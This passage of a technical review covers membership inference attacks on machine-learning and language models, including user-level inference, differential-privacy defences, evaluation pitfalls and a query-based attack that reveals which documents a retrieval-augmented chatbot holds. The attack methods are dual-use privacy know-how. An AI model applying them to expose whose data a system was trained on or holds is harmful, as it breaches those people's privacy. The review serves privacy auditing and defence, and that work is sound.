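Najeeb Jebreel, David Sánchez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that researchers overstate the danger. For an attack to count as a real threat, they require that:

- membership could disclose something sensitive with certainty;
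- the target model is not badly overfitted;
- its accuracy is close to the best available;
- at least 95% of the people or records accused of membership are members;
- the attack is affordable.

They reviewed 13 influential attacks, mostly on images and tables of personal data, and none met all of the last four conditions. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset were reliable when 10% of candidates were members. On a set of newsgroup posts, one of the two text collections, the share of accusations that were correct fell from 96% when half the candidates were members to 74% when 10% were.

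This last problem had been raised by Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. Their example is a model trained on patients admitted to hospital during an epidemic, where the non-members could be everyone else in the city. If a share p of candidates are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR),

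where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With the 19% and 5% reported for the distress classifier, only about 4% of accusations would be correct if 1% of the candidate conversations were members. To reach 95% while still catching 19% of members, the attacker would have to bring the false-positive rate down to about 0.01%.

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 19/5, or 3.8, whatever the odds were before. This is of little use to someone searching through a whole city, but it is more useful to an attacker who already has reason to suspect one person. If other evidence puts the probability at 30%, a flag raises it to 62%.

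The tests described here all concerned single texts, but results from several texts can be combined into stronger evidence. A member with 25 texts in the training set would typically have about five of them flagged. If the texts are independent, that result raises the probability that the person is a member from 1% to about 25%. These calculations assume that the attack works as well on those texts as it did in the test.

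The review's other conditions also apply less well to text. It argues that certainty is impossible unless the training data covers a whole population, because several people may share the details the attacker knows. That is plausible for age and postcode, but two people are unlikely to write the same paragraph. An employer may also act on a suspicion far below 95%. LiRA, a leading attack, needs 32 to 256 shadow models, according to the review. Training that many takes a lot of computation for a large image model, but the smallest safety classifier took only eight minutes to train on one graphics processor.

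Another reply is that membership inference is useful as an audit even if few outsiders could exploit it. A developer knows which texts are members, so the base rate does not matter, and a successful attack proves that the model leaks. An attack can also test a claimed privacy guarantee. Under ε-differential privacy, the true-positive rate cannot exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate. Rates of 19% and 5% would therefore rule out any ε below about 1.33, ignoring sampling error. A failed attack does not prove that the model doesn't leak, because a better one might succeed.

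Audits by outsiders are harder. Elmahdy and colleagues suggest that people could plant unusual sequences in their own posts and later check whether a company's classifier has memorised them, but their method needed too many copies to be practical for most people. An auditor may also be unable to obtain suitable texts for building the attack. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2026) considers auditors who want to know whether a developer trained a model on harmful content but face legal and ethical limits on collecting examples of it. The leading attacks failed under those conditions.

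## User-level inference against large language models

When the target model generates text, the attacker scores a text by the probability of the whole text, not of a label. This is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token after the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

An outsider therefore no longer has to guess how a nurse labelled a message, but does need the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't return.

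### Inferring a person from other texts

The closest documented successor to the 2021 paper is the attack by Kandpal and colleagues, who cite it as earlier work on user-level membership inference. Their attack is a form of user inference, so the attacker needs only m other texts by the same person and a reference model that was never fine-tuned on that person's data, such as the pretrained model the developer started from. The attacker computes

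T = (1/m) Σ log [p_target(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ)]

and concludes that the person's data was used if T is above a threshold. Each term measures how much more probable fine-tuning made one text, which is a common score for sample-level membership inference. T is therefore an average of per-text membership scores, like the threshold attack on users in the 2021 study.

Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a chatbot on its patients' messages, and an employer has three of an employee's emails, none of which the clinic has seen. The emails' log probabilities are −62, −48 and −80 under the chatbot, and −65, −50 and −84 under the pretrained model. The differences are 3, 2 and 4, so T is 3. Fine-tuning could raise the emails' log probabilities in this way if the employee's messages to the clinic had the same sign-off, misspellings or favourite phrases.

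Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model on texts by some users and held out the other users. They also set aside 10% of each user's texts for the attacker.

| Dataset | Users | Texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 91,000 | 0.88 |
| CC News | 2,839 websites | 660,000 | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 1,002,000 | 0.56 |

These results are evidence that a model learns something about a person beyond the individual texts it was trained on, which the 2021 comparison could not show. During fine-tuning, the loss on unseen texts fell for users in the training set and rose for other users, and the attack's AUC rose as the gap between the two groups widened. A model with ten times as many parameters had nearly the same gap on CC News and nearly the same AUC.

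### Why some people are easier to detect

Kandpal and colleagues derive two bounds for an idealised case, in which the target has learned the distribution of all users' texts perfectly and the reference has learned the same distribution without user u. The expected score T̄ then satisfies

log αᵤ + KL(Dᵤ‖D₋ᵤ) < T̄ ≤ αᵤ · χ²(Dᵤ‖D₋ᵤ),

where αᵤ is the user's share of the training data, Dᵤ is the distribution of their texts and D₋ᵤ is that of everyone else's. KL and χ² are two measures of how far apart the distributions are. By the upper bound, someone who contributes little and writes like everyone else gets a score near zero. By the lower bound, someone whose writing is distinctive enough gets a high score even with a small share.

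Enron users are easier to detect than Reddit users for two reasons. Each Enron sender wrote an average of 0.7% of the emails, while each Reddit account wrote an average of 0.02% of the comments. Emails also contain names, addresses and signatures.

The average website contributed only about 0.035% of CC News, so share alone probably doesn't explain why the AUC was higher for CC News than for Reddit. Duplicates account for much of the difference, since 11% of the articles had exact copies on the same website and removing the copies lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.59. Copies of some of the attacker's supposedly unseen articles were probably in the training set. If so, the 0.66 partly measures the easier attack with exact training texts.

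Even a short repeated phrase makes a person easier to detect. When the researchers created artificial users by inserting the same ten tokens into every comment by a real Reddit user, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.65.

Having more texts from the same source helped less than the earlier averaging example suggests. On CC News, the AUC was 0.62 with one article and 0.68 with 50. If the scores were normally distributed and independent, 50 articles would have raised it to about 0.98. By this rough calculation, the 50 articles helped about as much as two or three independent ones. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on news makes all articles from some websites more probable, even if those websites were not in the training set. Averaging over more articles from the same website doesn't remove this error.

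### Protecting texts and protecting people

A differential privacy guarantee for single texts protects a person less the more texts they contributed. The median Enron sender has 279 emails, about 250 of which would be available for training, so a guarantee of ε = 2 per email adds up to about ε = 500 for the person, which is too weak to protect them meaningfully. To guarantee privacy per text, the training algorithm limits how much each text can change the model at each step, then adds enough noise to hide a change of that size. A guarantee per person requires limiting the combined effect of all of someone's texts and adding enough noise to hide it.

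Kandpal and colleagues tested only the guarantee per text, on the Enron emails.

| | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 32 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Members caught at a 5% false-positive rate | 11.8% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Loss on new texts | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.43 |

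The noise made the attack much weaker, even though the formal privacy guarantee for a whole person was extremely weak. This may be partly because the models trained with it learned less in general. Ordinary training reached a lower loss than the ε = 32 model after only a third of a pass through the data. Comparing the attacks on models with equal loss would separate the effect of learning less from any other protection the noise gives.

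At a 1% false-positive rate, privacy training seems to make the attack more successful, but the evidence is weak. Only 68 of the 136 senders were members, so the reported percentages amount to three members identified without privacy training and six or seven with it.

A per-person guarantee is harder because a dataset contains far fewer people than texts, which makes each person's contribution harder to hide. When the study appeared in 2024, the available methods were designed for small models and did not scale to large ones, though follow-up work that year made progress.

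Simpler defences had mixed results:

- Limiting each person's contribution worked well. For artificial CC News users, the AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 training documents each to almost 0.5 with five. But a developer needs many users to afford this.
- Limiting the size of training updates without adding noise had no effect.
- Stopping training early helped little, according to the researchers, because the AUC reached 95% of its final value after 5% of training on CC News and 18% on Reddit. This understates the possible benefit, since guessing already gives 0.5. For Reddit, 95% of the final AUC is 0.53, only about half of the attack's final lead over guessing.

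### From a score to an accusation

To interpret a high score, an auditor needs to know how often non-members score as high. *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (Liu, Zou and Zhu, 2026) estimates this using texts by people known not to be in the training data. For each of the target person's texts, the method finds the share q of these non-members' texts that score at least as high. It then averages −log q over the person's texts, treating any q below 0.05 as 0.05 to limit how much one extreme text can raise the average.

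For example, one person's two texts might both have q values of 0.15, while another's have values of 0.01 and 1. Without the cap, the averages are 1.90 and 2.30, so the second person looks more like a member because of a single text. With the cap, the second average drops to 1.50 and the first person ranks higher.

The auditor then compares the target person's score with the scores of a second group of L known non-members. If k of them score at least as high as the target, the p-value is (k + 1)/(L + 1). If the auditor labels people as members only when the p-value is at most 5%, the false-positive rate is also at most 5%, provided that a non-member target is statistically interchangeable with the comparison group.

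On Reddit, CC News, Enron and comments by Chromium developers, this method had a higher average AUC than plain averaging and the other ways of combining scores that Liu and colleagues tried. The attacker had at most 16 texts per person, none of them used in training. The size of the comparison group limits how strong the evidence of membership can be. With the 59 non-members used for three of the datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1.7%, so nobody could be identified as a member at the 1% level, which requires at least 99 non-members.

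Finding suitable non-members may be the harder problem. Liu and colleagues suggest using accounts created after the model's update. But people with newer accounts write about newer events, so they may not be interchangeable with someone whose texts are older.

### Differences in date and origin that look like membership

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) showed that a difference in dates between members and non-members can give misleading results. They ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. When members and non-members came from the same collection, AUCs were below 0.6 for almost every kind of text. One reason is that developers usually train large models on a huge amount of text, using each document only about once. Another is that many non-members share long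 phrases with members.

The researchers then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, while the members dated from before March 2020. Against the largest model, the AUC of an attack with a reference model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. Only the non-members had changed, so the attack was largely detecting the age of the articles. Several earlier studies that reported AUCs above 0.7 had also chosen non-members by date. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a later check in which simple classifiers beat the best reported attacks on several such benchmarks without querying the target model.

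Machine-written non-members cause the opposite error. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) tested a loss attack on GPT-Neo in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*. The attack had an AUC of 0.66 when the non-members were human-written Wikipedia text, but 0.20 when Llama 3.1 wrote them, meaning that it usually rated machine-written text as more likely to be training data than the real members. Language models tend to write text to which other language models also assign high probability.

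A reference model corrected for this when Llama 3.1 generated the text, with an AUC of 0.59 compared with 0.61 for human text. But it failed when GPT-Neo itself generated the text, and the AUC fell to 0.06. The attack by Kandpal and colleagues also relies on a reference model, so it might wrongly identify people who write with the target model's help as members.

### Single documents and collections in pretraining

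Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether stronger attacks would succeed where simple ones had failed. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used LiRA, which compares the target's loss on a text with the losses of models that did and didn't train on it. With 128 such reference models and one pass through a typical amount of training data, the AUC was below 0.7 for every model, including 0.699 for one with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Half of all candidate texts were members, and of the 1,000 that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, 287 were non-members.

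Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the attack's AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. This effect of repetition may be one reason attacks on fine-tuned models often do better, since developers commonly fine-tune for several passes.

Combining documents can also make weak evidence useful. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined several membership scores for each passage, then compared all the passages in a collection with passages from known non-members. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUC on scientific papers was 0.50 for a sentence, 0.70 for a whole paper and 0.94 for a collection of 500 papers. Combining passages does not help if single passages carry no signal, as with code from GitHub, where the AUC for 500 documents was still 0.50.

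The figures for collections are less certain than those for single texts because the researchers drew 1,000 overlapping collections from limited pools of documents. Any chance difference between the member and non-member pools recurs in every comparison, and combining documents magnifies both that difference and the effect of membership. On Hacker News, the AUC averaged 0.71 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.34, so the result evidently varied widely between runs.

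Puerto and colleagues also trained a smaller Pythia model further on Wikipedia, using LoRA. The AUC was 0.58 for a single passage and 0.997 for a collection of 500 documents. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack on GPT-2 detected 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning but only 1.5% after LoRA. The Pythia results qualify this finding, because they suggest that LoRA may make single texts hard to detect but still leave a large collection easy to detect.

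Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched groups with a randomised experiment. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents into the training data, choosing between the two by coin flip. The institute's own model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as an ideal reference that no real attacker would have.

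Even with this reference, an attack on new documents inserted once had an AUC of 0.77 and identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. But 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the model had trained on a collection. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the public checkpoint from before the final stage, a more realistic case that corresponds to the reference Kandpal and colleagues used.

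The experiment also revealed a likely source of false accusations. Inserting a scientific paper raised its average log probability per token by 0.023 more than that of its held-out partner. However, papers that were never inserted also gained 0.042, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. User inference depends on this spillover between related texts, but it also occurs between texts by different authors. A non-member who writes about the same subjects as the members can be mistaken for one, so an auditor needs to compare people with others who write about similar subjects.

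### Houmansadr's later work

Houmansadr has continued to work on membership inference. He and Yuefeng Peng, Jaechul Roh and Subhransu Maji developed an attack on image classifiers that needs only one predicted label, which they describe in *OSLO* (2024). The paper does not cite the 2021 study.

The attacker trains substitute models on similar images and uses them to alter an image just enough that a model not trained on it would misclassify it. If the target still classifies the altered image correctly, the attacker labels the original a member, because it usually takes a larger change to make a model misclassify an image it trained on. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 96% of the images the attack labeled as members were members. The best earlier label-only attack reached 71% and needed about 6,000 queries per image. At 96% precision, the new attack found only about 5% of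 members, so it is better at identifying a few members reliably than at finding them all. Using it on text would be harder, since words can't be changed as gradually as pixels.

Houmansadr and Peng also worked with Ali Naseh and others on *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which attacks systems that look up documents in a database before answering a question. Here a member is a document in the database, whether or not the model was trained on it. The attack sends the system 30 ordinary yes-or-no questions about a document and counts the correct answers, with a penalty for "I don't know" replies. Across three collections of scientific and medical documents and four language models, the AUC was between 0.93 and 0.995.

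These AUCs are far higher than those for pretraining data because the system has the document's full text available when it answers. But the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from 26% to 91%. The attack works less well when the model can answer from general knowledge. The researchers removed near-copies of the non-members from the database, and in a real system such copies could lead the attack to flag non-members as members. Still, a clinic that never trained a model on its patients' messages could reveal whose messages it holds if it let a chatbot look them up.
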